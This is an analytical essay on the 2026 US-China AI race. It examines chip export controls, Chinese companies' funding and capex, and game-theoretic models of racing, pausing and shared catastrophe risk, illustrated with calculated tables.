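American policy on chips loosened and then tightened during 2026. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But an American official told Congress in July that exports of Nvidia's H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported August deliveries of only about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent.

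Each company's American licence is thought to have covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By 19 November Nvidia was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). An H200 has about the same peak performance as an H100, so those 20,000 chips added less than 1% to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies have.

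Rented computing power matters far more. A Chinese company needs an American licence to buy advanced chips, even for a subsidiary abroad, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But it could rent them from someone else's data centre in Southeast Asia. IFP estimated in October that rented chips could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

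On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this route with a rule requiring suppliers to get a licence for any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain one.

The effects appeared within weeks. Zhipu fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its rival Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. But those suppliers can't meet the demand. The American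 rules also restrict Chinese chip designers' use of Samsung's and TSMC's factories, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding.

The shortage is worse for some uses than for others. Tencent's executives said in November that Chinese chips were sufficient for inference, which means running trained models, but that training the company's next model would now take longer (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba said that its own chips could already train very large models, but it does not expect to increase production until 2027 or 2028. The American rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

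So the limit is tightest on training frontier models, which is the spending most like race spending, and loosest on everyday applications. China's budgets could therefore look focused on applications even if China cared as much about AGI as the United States does.

### Access to money

A loan offer would have shown whether Karl, the baker, was short of cash. DeepSeek was in a similar position when it completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan and Tencent about 10 billion, according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026).

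In the unconfirmed transcript of his meeting with investors, Liang says that it would be ideal to spend all the money within six months, because Nvidia chips are better to own than cash. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and could not train a model as large as the biggest American ones. In the extracts published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says that training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. He told the investors that a shortage of computing power, not a lack of will, keeps DeepSeek from building larger models.

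Liang sounds as if he would invest more if he had more money. But a founder who is raising money has good reason to say that he could use more of it. He also told investors that he buys as many chips as he can "at a reasonable price", while someone who expected $5.76 back from each extra dollar would be willing to pay more than that. And DeepSeek's whole funding round equals only about 5% of China's AI capex for the year.

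The large companies have stretched their budgets. Rhodium Group finds that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu's combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Free cash flow at the five largest American cloud companies also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. The American companies made up for it by borrowing, mostly through long-term bonds. They raised a net $163 billion from debt in those six months, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025.

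Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales, and have not yet turned to the bond market. According to Stan, Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that a shortage of finance "will be probably more decisive" than the chip shortage in the long run. Start-ups have the most trouble raising money. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* compares two sets of funding data and finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups raised over the same period.

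I would not call this a hard limit for Alibaba or Tencent, though.

Each made a net profit of about 65 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to Ganglani, and a company that profitable can usually borrow. If its managers thought that investing another dollar would return several, they would probably be selling bonds already. They may hold back because a single company would collect only part of the national prize, or because there is no point in borrowing to buy chips that nobody will sell them. For these companies, the evidence is much stronger for a chip shortage than for a money shortage.

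### Similar effort from smaller businesses

Chinese cloud companies spend nearly as much as American ones in proportion to their size. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, capex was 111% of cloud revenue at the Chinese companies and 119% at the American ones, according to the Jefferies figures in 金融界. In the second quarter alone, the Chinese share was higher, at 176% against 130%. (The article carries a notice that AI wrote it from third-party data, so the figures deserve some caution.)

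If the same shares held for all of each country's AI capex, the difference in intensity would explain a factor of only about 1.07 in the spending gap. The remaining factor of 5.4 would come from the size of the businesses. American and Chinese managers may then have quite similar expectations, with the Americans spending more because they have more customers and cash.

But the size of a cloud business partly depends on what its managers believed a few years ago. A company that expected a lot from AI in 2023 bought chips early, and by 2026 it was earning cloud revenue by renting them out. Some of that revenue comes from AI laboratories whose investors are betting on AGI. Still, today's beliefs can't explain the whole difference, because the American companies already had very large cloud businesses before the AI boom.

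A chip shortage also distorts the comparison. A cloud company that can't get chips spends less on capex and has less to sell, so both numbers in the ratio fall, and the ratio can look normal even in a severe shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said that the November rule will affect next year's products and that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45%. Similar ratios are therefore compatible with a tight limit on China, similar beliefs in the two countries, and companies that build only what their customers order.

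### Where the state puts its money

The main reply to the shortage argument is that Beijing could relieve a shortage of money. A government that valued winning at trillions of dollars would lend its laboratories whatever they could use. China's government gives its heaviest support to semiconductors, according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, and Rhodium expects state investment to stay focused on chips instead of frontier laboratories. Liang told his investors that the government would not give him any money.

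There is a good economic case for these priorities. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's open AI models and its strength in manufacturing reinforce each other, because open models let factories, logistics networks and robot makers use AI cheaply. A government that accepts this argument would spend on adoption even if chips were plentiful.

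Support for chipmakers is weak evidence of low expectations, though. If laboratories can't buy enough chips, giving them more money mostly raises the price of the available chips. A country that wanted to win but was short of chips would build chip factories first, which in the model means raising its own spending limit. Money for AI in factories and hospitals is better evidence of a different goal.

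Beijing's treatment of the H200 is even better evidence. The first chips arrived in August because China had loosened its own block on importing them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Leaders who expected AGI within two or three years and feared losing would presumably have let in every chip that Washington was willing to license. Keeping foreign chips out makes sense for a government that worries more about depending on American suppliers and thinks it has time to build up its own.

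The Chinese state has some money in frontier laboratories, so the claim that it ignores them also goes too far. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes dedicated national AI funds and hundreds of billions of yuan in commitments to AI ventures. The data company WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, some through several layers of ownership. Such stakes give laboratories some public money, but they are small compared with a government programme to build AGI.

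China's preference for cheap, widely used AI may itself result from the shortage. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied the code of language-model projects to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly restricted computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

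The timing suggests that Chinese developers adapted to the controls, but other things happened in the same years, and both governments had promoted open-source AI before the controls. Copying code also costs almost nothing, so it is weak evidence about billion-dollar budgets. If the controls did change Chinese strategy, a low Chinese prize and a low spending limit are not really rival explanations, because years of scarce chips could have persuaded Chinese companies that the frontier was not worth pursuing. A sudden supply of chips would not immediately change their minds.

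### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Spending in both countries roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, which gives us a rough test. In 2025, American spending was $380 billion and Chinese spending was $65 billion, so the Tullock contest implies prizes of about $3.0 trillion and $0.52 trillion. The table starts from these prizes and changes one or two things at a time. The rows with a spending limit assume that China wanted to spend more in both years.

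| What changed after 2025 (illustration, $ billions) | American spending in 2026 | Chinese spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 800 | 139 |
| American prize doubles | 442 | 38 |
| Both prizes double | 760 | 130 |
| China's limit rises from 65 to 139 | 512 | 139 |
| American prize doubles and China's limit rises to 139 | 781 | 139 |

As before, growing American optimism cannot explain the change by itself. With no limit on either side's spending, it could not have brought American spending to $800 billion, because the favourite always spends less than the underdog's prize, which is about $520 billion here. Easier access to chips in China is a better explanation, but it accounts for less than a third of the American increase.

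Two rows come close to the observed figures. In one, both countries came to value the prize about twice as highly. In the other, only the Americans did, while Chinese companies got more chips. The second explanation has some independent support. Tencent's capex fell in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips, according to Rhodium, whereas Alibaba could make its own and had better access to data centres abroad. The supply of Chinese-made chips improved in 2026.

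Tencent's spending jumped by more than Alibaba's once chip supply improved, as we would expect if the shortage had been holding Tencent back. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capex was 527% higher than a year earlier, and Alibaba's was 60% higher. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, and would have spent about 21 billion if it had matched Alibaba's growth rate. This comparison is the best evidence that a chip shortage limited Chinese spending in 2025. But it covers only two companies and one quarter, and Tencent may also have become more ambitious about AI during the year.

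Ordinary demand could explain the doubling without any race. If customers in both countries wanted twice as much AI, companies in both would build twice as much, whatever they thought about AGI. This explanation fits Alibaba well, since its AI and cloud revenue grew by 53%, not far behind its capex growth. It fits Tencent badly, because revenue from the division that includes its cloud grew by only 9.4%, and the company's capex for the quarter was larger than that division's revenue. Tencent also uses chips for advertising and its own products, though, so some of the demand may not appear in that division's revenue.

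The most likely explanation is that demand grew in both countries and better chip supply let Chinese companies respond to it. Chinese beliefs about AGI may also have changed, but the spending figures can be explained without such a change.

### What the fall in AI shares could reveal

AI shares fell in both countries in the autumn of 2026. By 20 November, China's STAR 50 index of technology companies had fallen 43% since late July, according to New York Times figures that Stan reports. A fall in share prices makes it harder for companies to raise money but doesn't take away the chips they already have, so it could help to show whether money or chips are scarcer.

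AsiaOne reports that Chinese chipmakers still could not keep up with demand in early December. If money were the tighter limit, Chinese companies would instead be cancelling orders, and chipmakers would have spare stock. But the November rule had just pushed buyers towards Chinese chips, so demand might have weakened without it.

Share prices could also be evidence about beliefs. Suppose the fall reflects a real loss of confidence that shrinks the American prize by a quarter. If China has been spending as much as it wants to, the Tullock contest predicts that American spending will fall to about $726 billion and that China, facing a weaker rival, will raise its own to $168 billion. If China has been spending all it can, American spending would fall further, to about $674 billion, and Chinese spending would stay at $139 billion.

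The new American rule has probably made this test unreliable, because it lowers China's limit at the same time. Chinese cloud companies' AI investment will probably slow, according to AsiaOne's sources, and Tencent's total spending will probably fall in 2027. Alibaba may also lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. A fall in Chinese spending next year would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese companies had lost interest in AI.

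Comparing companies would tell us more than the national totals do. Zhipu and MiniMax depend on investors, while Alibaba and Tencent have large profits from other businesses. If only the start-ups cut their orders for chips, money is probably the reason. If Alibaba and Tencent turned down good chips they could easily afford, it would be much harder to blame a shortage for China's low spending.

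## Published AI race models with a shared risk of catastrophe

Of the models described so far, only the RAND model allows the race to end in a disaster that ruins both sides. Several models published in 2025 and 2026 also include this risk, so a side that hurries raises both its own chance of winning and the chance of disaster. No AI has yet caused such a disaster, so the modellers take their numbers from hypothetical scenarios and expert opinion. Most of these models also give both sides the same prize. If China's prize is smaller, the race usually becomes safer, but an agreement to slow down can become harder to keep.

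### Why racing labs accept so much danger

In the model by Gan, three labs race through the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Faster research shortens the takeoff but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is none, every lab keeps a basic value B, and the winner also gets a prize Π. A lab with a chance p of winning therefore expects

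(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (Π·p + B).

Suppose all three labs put half their computing power into research. If they all took a month longer, the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff) would fall by 8.3 percentage points. A lab that delays alone removes only the danger from its own work, a third of the total, or about 2.75 points. The delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by 2.5% through a lower chance at the prize. Together these losses equal the gain, so no lab slows down.

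Applying the same rule to all three labs removes the full 8.3 points and leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged. The only loss is the 0.25%, so the labs would want the rule to slow them a great deal.

| Three labs | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
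| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-month figure is high partly because delay has few downsides in this model. The labs discount the future at only 3% a year, and Gan leaves out what they earn from customers and what the public loses by waiting for better AI. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the takeoff would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

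How much of the danger is attributed to the prize depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first, by awarding the prize by lottery, closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, as the second row of the table shows. If each lab first took full account of the danger it causes, removing the contest afterwards would close only 39% of the gap.

### Where the numbers come from, and when they fail

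The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example supplies a fourth target, that strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan represents those rules as a 12-month pause and uses this target to calculate how quickly safety research reduces danger. The half share for research is also an assumption, so the model explains why labs would race at that speed but doesn't show how fast they actually race.

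If racing at full speed carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule would cut that chance to 3.8%. Awarding the prize by lottery would then close 69% of the gap instead of 91%.

The fit to the half share fails, as before, if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, because a short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months and a lab can reduce its exposure by getting through them quickly. The fit also fails if over about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful AI at all, rather than from training a more powerful one, or if a 12-month pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49%, because in both cases a month of delay adds too little safety.

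The remaining failure matters most, because many experts hold the belief that causes it. The fit fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. (Those surveys weren't about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future.) At 10%, a month's delay by all three labs would remove only 0.63 points of hazard, or 0.21 for each lab. That is less than the 0.25% a lab would lose to discounting alone, so it would put more than half of its computing power into research even without a prize for speed. A failed fit can therefore mean that the labs would race even faster than the scenario assumes.

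### A smaller Chinese prize

Gan gives every lab the same prize. We can adapt the model to two countries that start level, each with its own prize. A country then slows down until another month's delay by both countries would lower the cumulative hazard by

2r + 2κ · Π·p·(1 − p) / (Π·p + B),

where r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, κ is the contest sensitivity of 0.075, and Π and p are that country's own prize and chance of winning. A country with a larger prize accepts more danger.

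If both prizes are three times B, the expression equals 5.0% for each country. Each puts about 11% of its computing power into research, the takeoff lasts about 28 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%.

Now divide China's prize by 5.8, the ratio that the Tullock contest and the all-pay auction implied for 2026. Each country's speed depends on its chance of winning, which depends on both speeds, so we have to solve for them together. The results are illustrations calculated from Gan's parameters:

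| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction that justifies a month's delay | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Computing power for research | 6% | 1.6% |
| Length of takeoff | 32 months | 42 months |
| Chance of winning | 67% | 33% |

China slows down because it has less to win. The United States slows down too, because it can stay ahead of a slower rival without hurrying. The chance of catastrophe falls from 53% to about 35%. If China later came to value the prize as much as the United States does, the risk would rise again, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

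### Copying and the value of waiting

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that trails in AI and both does its own research and copies the leader. Its research adds a steady amount of progress, while copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so copying slows down as the gap narrows.

The AI Futures Project's example puts the follower four to eight months behind and assumes that it would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. For a six-month lead, Gan calculates that 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from copying. If most of it came from the follower's own research, catching up would take closer to six months than twelve. The 81% is derived from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured the actual share.

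A simpler version of the model assumes that research doesn't speed up over time. In that version, if the follower waited instead of doing its own research, its lag would settle at the assumed lead divided by the share of its progress that comes from copying.

| Assumed lead | Share of progress from copying | Lag with no research of its own (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 4.3 months |
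| 6 months | 80% | 7.5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 13.7 months |

If the leader is six months ahead, the follower could give up its own research, rely on copying, and fall only another month and a half behind. In this position, China could expect AGI soon and still spend little on reaching it, but it could never overtake the United States by copying alone. The calculation also assumes that copying is free, but a laboratory needs chips and skilled staff to reproduce its rivals' work.

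Copying also means the leader loses less of its lead by waiting, since a leader six months ahead can stop for 12 months before the follower draws level. This may be too optimistic for the United States. The calibration sets the follower's own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, but China has about a sixth of America's computing power. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a sixth would give China about 41% of the American speed. In Gan's closest case, where the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed, copying supplies 41% of the follower's progress and the follower catches up in 7.6 months.

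If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same but the time to respond to cheating shrinks. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, even during a pause. A follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheats after two years. The countries therefore have to monitor each other more and more intensively to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

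### An agreement with a rival that cares less

The 19-month figure is based on the assumption that both countries have the same stakes. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, and the countries split that value equally if both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

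Suppose China catches the United States cheating. China's expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it keeps waiting. It therefore restarts, and fear of this helps deter the United States from cheating.

If control is worth only 2 to China, restarting brings it 0.6 × (1 + 1) − 0.8 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it gets by waiting. The United States can therefore cheat without provoking a response, and it expects 3.2 from cheating, compared with 2.5 from keeping the agreement. No amount of monitoring would help, because China would not restart even if it detected the cheating.

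With these costs and risks, China's threat to restart is credible only if China values control at more than about 2.7, two thirds of the value the Americans place on it. The late believer in the RAND game had the same problem with credibility, because it preferred not to retaliate.

### Why the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't slow the race at all. Two countries are about to deploy AGI, which is worth V. Deploying it costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both countries lose D. If it is, the second country still gets a share S of the value by following. The two payoffs are

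going first: (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

going second: S·π·V − (1 − π)·D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both lines. When a country compares them, the loss cancels, and going first is better if (1 − 2S)·π·V is greater than I. The threshold is therefore

V = I / ((1 − 2S)·π).

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment costs $1 trillion, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the second country gets 10% of the value. Each country wants to go first if AGI is worth at least $1.6 trillion, whether a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion.

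A country expects to profit from going first only if the first line is above zero, and that line still depends on D, the cost of a catastrophe to each country. If D is $10 trillion, AGI has to be worth at least $4.2 trillion for a country to expect a profit. If AGI is worth between $1.6 trillion and $4.2 trillion, a country deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as D grows.

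The cancellation assumes that if one country waits, its rival deploys. In the second line, the waiting country is exposed to the catastrophe only because its rival has deployed. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than an expected loss, so two countries that trusted each other could both wait throughout the suicide region. Tan rules this out by treating the race as already under way, so that each country expects the other to deploy if it doesn't.

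### When only one side deploys early

If AGI is worth 5.8 times as much to the United States as to China, China would rather follow than lead until AGI is worth $1.6 trillion to it and $9.1 trillion to the United States. Below that point, China also has no reason to deploy if the United States waits, because it would expect a loss. The United States' decision depends on whether it knows that China has these incentives.

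| Value of AGI to the United States (illustration) | Equal values | Lower Chinese value, but the US expects China to deploy | Lower Chinese value, and the US knows China will wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.6 trillion | Neither deploys | Neither deploys | Neither deploys |
| $1.6–4.2 trillion | Both rush to be first | Only the US deploys, at an expected loss | Neither deploys |
| $4.2–9.1 trillion | Both rush to be first | Only the US deploys | Only the US deploys |
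| Over $9.1 trillion | Both rush to be first | Both rush to be first | Both rush to be first |

Beliefs about the rival matter most in the second row, where the United States deploys too early only if it wrongly believes China is about to deploy. In the last column, the cost of a catastrophe deters the Americans again, because they can avoid one by waiting. But if a catastrophe would cost each country more than about $28 trillion, AGI has to be worth over $9.1 trillion to the Americans before they expect a profit. At that value China also wants to go first, and part of the suicide region returns.

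A larger share S for the second country also delays deployment. If S is 30% instead of 10%, the threshold for wanting to go first doubles to $3.1 trillion, and at 50% neither country ever wants to go first. China may have a high threshold for this reason if it expects to copy American AGI quickly.

### Trusting only one's own safety

So far both countries have thought AGI equally safe whoever builds it. If a country believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel. With S at zero, going first is better than going second by

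π_own·V − I + D·(π_own − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is what a country believes it gains by preventing its rival's less safe deployment. Suppose again that deployment costs $1 trillion, and that a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 75%. Without the premium, the country would want to go first once AGI was worth $1.25 trillion to it. If a catastrophe would cost it $10 trillion, the premium is $0.5 trillion and the threshold falls to about $0.6 trillion. At $20 trillion, it wants to go first even if AGI is worth nothing to it.

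A worse catastrophe now speeds up the race. Both countries can act on the belief that their own AGI is safer, even though at most one of them can be right. The premium could also draw China into the race even if it cares little about AGI, if its leaders thought the Americans were about to deploy something dangerous. Tan concludes that a smaller AI disaster, which many people expect to serve as a warning, could accelerate the race by making each country more afraid of the other's AI.

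### What each side knows about the other

Whether the countries can wait depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two identical firms, each of which advances a dangerous technology until it chooses to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

They first assume that each firm sees at once when the other stops, and that rationality is common knowledge: both firms are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows, and so on. The race then goes no further than the point where a firm would stop if its rival were frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, being rational, stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

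Common knowledge limits the race but doesn't prevent it. In one example, two firms that don't compete for market share stop after 1.0 units of time. With moderate competition, the formulas imply that they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 units.

The limit disappears if firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, or if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. In another example, a firm takes two units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both always race until disaster strikes. Above about 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. These percentages are low because the assumed danger is very high.

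In a race between the United States and China, even a rational rival may never stop if it expects an enormous prize or thinks the danger is negligible. If the two countries disagree about AGI, each would have to know when the other would stop, and public statements are unreliable evidence of that when both sides can gain by misleading each other.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms always race when the danger is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Unlike in Tan's model, the danger deters them, because a firm that holds back can expect its rival to hold back too. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, holding back becomes harder to sustain.

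### Racing or pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reduce the decision to a single choice between racing and pausing, made by a leading country and a trailing one. The prize is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both countries lose C. Depending on these values and on the gap between the countries, they can end up in four situations:

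- In "Safe Harmony", both pause.
- In "Preemption", both race.
- In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to, so they may both pause or both race.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the trailing country races to overtake it.

In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% as a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, to cover a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, but in one large survey between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction.

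They give both countries the same W. But a country's decision depends only on its own W and on what its rival does, so we can lower China's in their formulas. With the 15% risk and their lower setting for technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), China pauses alongside the United States if

C > 5.18 · W · q − 1,

and pauses even if the United States races if

C > 19.7 · W · q − 1,

where q is the American chance of winning when both countries do the same thing. The American conditions are the same, with China's chance in place of q.

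Suppose the capability gap is 0.1, which makes q 73%, and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so C is 2. With a W of 1, the United States pauses if China pauses, because C is above 0.4, but races if China races, because C is below 4.3.

| China's W (illustration) | China pauses if the US pauses when C is above | China pauses even if the US races when C is above | Outcome when C is 2 |
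|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 13.4 | Both race |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 6.2 | Both race or both pause |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | Both pause |

As China expects to lose less by coming second, the outcome thus changes from a certain race to one that depends on trust, and then to a pause. In the last row, the Americans pause even though their view of what winning is worth hasn't changed.

The effect is just as strong when China is further behind. With a gap of 0.3, the United States has a 95% chance of winning if both countries race or both pause, and it pauses whatever China does. If China's W is 1, China races anyway, the outcome called "Subversion". If its W is 0.5, it pauses too. Falling behind discouraged the underdog in the Tullock contest, but here it makes racing more tempting, because racing costs no money and a country that would probably lose by playing safe gives up little by taking a risk.

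Cutting the 15% risk to 5% does not change the outcomes in the table, although the middle row's outcome then holds only narrowly, since China pauses alongside the United States only if C is above 1.9. Roussel and colleagues also use the risk figure to set how much speed a country gains by racing, so a lower risk makes racing both less dangerous and less useful. This may be why the outcomes change so little.

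## Which assumptions change the results most

The fitted American prize is 5.8 times the Chinese one. This ratio depends mainly on the assumptions that China could have spent more than it did, that each country acts as a single player, and that all capex is race spending. If one of them is wrong, the true ratio could be as high as 18, or 1 or less. Decisiveness hardly affects the prizes, although it can double China's chance of winning.

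Each row of the table changes one assumption of the Tullock fit. The rows that change the ratio come first, ordered by how much they change it. The rest are ordered by their effect on the American prize. All figures are illustrations, and prizes are in trillions of dollars.

| Changed assumption (illustration) | American prize | Chinese prize | Ratio | China's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 15% |
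| China spent all it could | 6.3 | 1.1 or more | 5.8 or less | 15% |
| Five American firms compete separately | 1.1 each | 1.1 | 1.0 | 15% |
| $100 billion on each side is ordinary investment | 14.0 | 0.8 | 18 | 5% |
| Difference-form contest with quadratic costs | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15% (assumed) |
| US recovers half of its capex, China three quarters | 5.4 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 8% |
| US recovers three quarters, China half | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 26% |
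| Americans think China wants the prize as much as they do | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Rhodium's Chinese total left out ByteDance | 5.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 17% |
| The race takes five years of spending | 25 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 15% |
| The loser keeps a quarter (prizes show the total value) | 12.7 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Each side thinks the other's prize equals its own | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 15% |
| All-pay auction | 9.2 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 9% |
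| Decisiveness of 0.5 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 29% |

### Decisiveness and rising costs

In the Tullock contest, raising m, the exponent on spending, from 0.5 to 1.14 keeps the American prize between $6.3 trillion and $7.7 trillion but lowers China's chance of winning from 29% to 12%. Each prize equals that side's spending divided by m·p1·p2, where p1 and p2 are the two sides' chances of winning. If m falls from 1 to 0.5, an extra dollar does less to raise the chance of winning, so it takes a larger prize to justify the same spending. But the American odds also fall from 5.8:1 to 2.4:1, and extra spending matters more in a more even race, so the two effects nearly cancel.

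*Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti 1999) gives the general condition for a steady equilibrium. At this prize ratio, that condition fails once m is above about 1.14. Between 1.14 and 2, there is still an equilibrium in which the United States spends a fixed amount and China randomly spends either one positive amount or nothing. If we fit the averages, the American prize rises from $6.6 trillion to $9.2 trillion over that range, and at m = 2 it equals the prize in the all-pay auction.

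The AI race may be several contests, such as those over chips, models and robots. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) studies rivals who choose their effort in each contest separately and win prizes according to how many contests they win. It proves that with three contests, a steady equilibrium exists if decisiveness is at most 0.5 in each, however unequal the players are. If decisiveness is 0.5 and the whole prize goes to whoever wins at least two of the three, the 2026 figures imply a prize of $6.2 trillion for the United States and $1.1 trillion for China, and a 21% chance that China wins.

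Rising costs have the same effect as lower decisiveness. Suppose a side's spending s is its effort x raised to a power g, so that s = x^g. Its effort is then s^(1/g), and the odds of winning are

(x1/x2)^m = (s1/s2)^(m/g).

The formula contains m and g only as the ratio m/g, so a contest with m = 1 and quadratic costs (g = 2) leads to the same spending as one with m = 0.5 and linear costs. *The theory of contests* (Corchón) and *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) both use this kind of substitution to turn differences in how effort works into differences in cost.

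So we could never use spending data to tell the two explanations apart, however many years of it we had. Engineering evidence might help. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, and research speed decides the race with a decisiveness (m) of 1, then decisiveness measured in spending is only 0.5.

### The contest function

In a difference-form contest with quadratic costs, as before, the American prize needs to be only √5.755, or 2.4, times the Chinese one.

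A much smaller disagreement about dates is enough to explain a ratio of 2.4 on its own. If both sides are certain of their dates and the discount rate is 10%, the gap between their dates is ln(2.4)/0.10, or about 9 years, instead of 17.5. With constant hazard rates and an American median of 5 years, the Chinese median is 22 years instead of 62.

The spending figures alone no longer determine the size of the prizes, because the decisiveness k is also unknown. We have to make another assumption, such as China's chance of winning. If that chance is 15%, the prizes are $4.2 trillion and $1.8 trillion. If it is 30%, they are $5.2 trillion and $2.2 trillion.

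Corchón objects to difference-form contests because the chances of winning depend on the units used to measure effort. Switching from dollars to cents changes those chances unless we also rescale k, whereas in a Tullock contest the units cancel.

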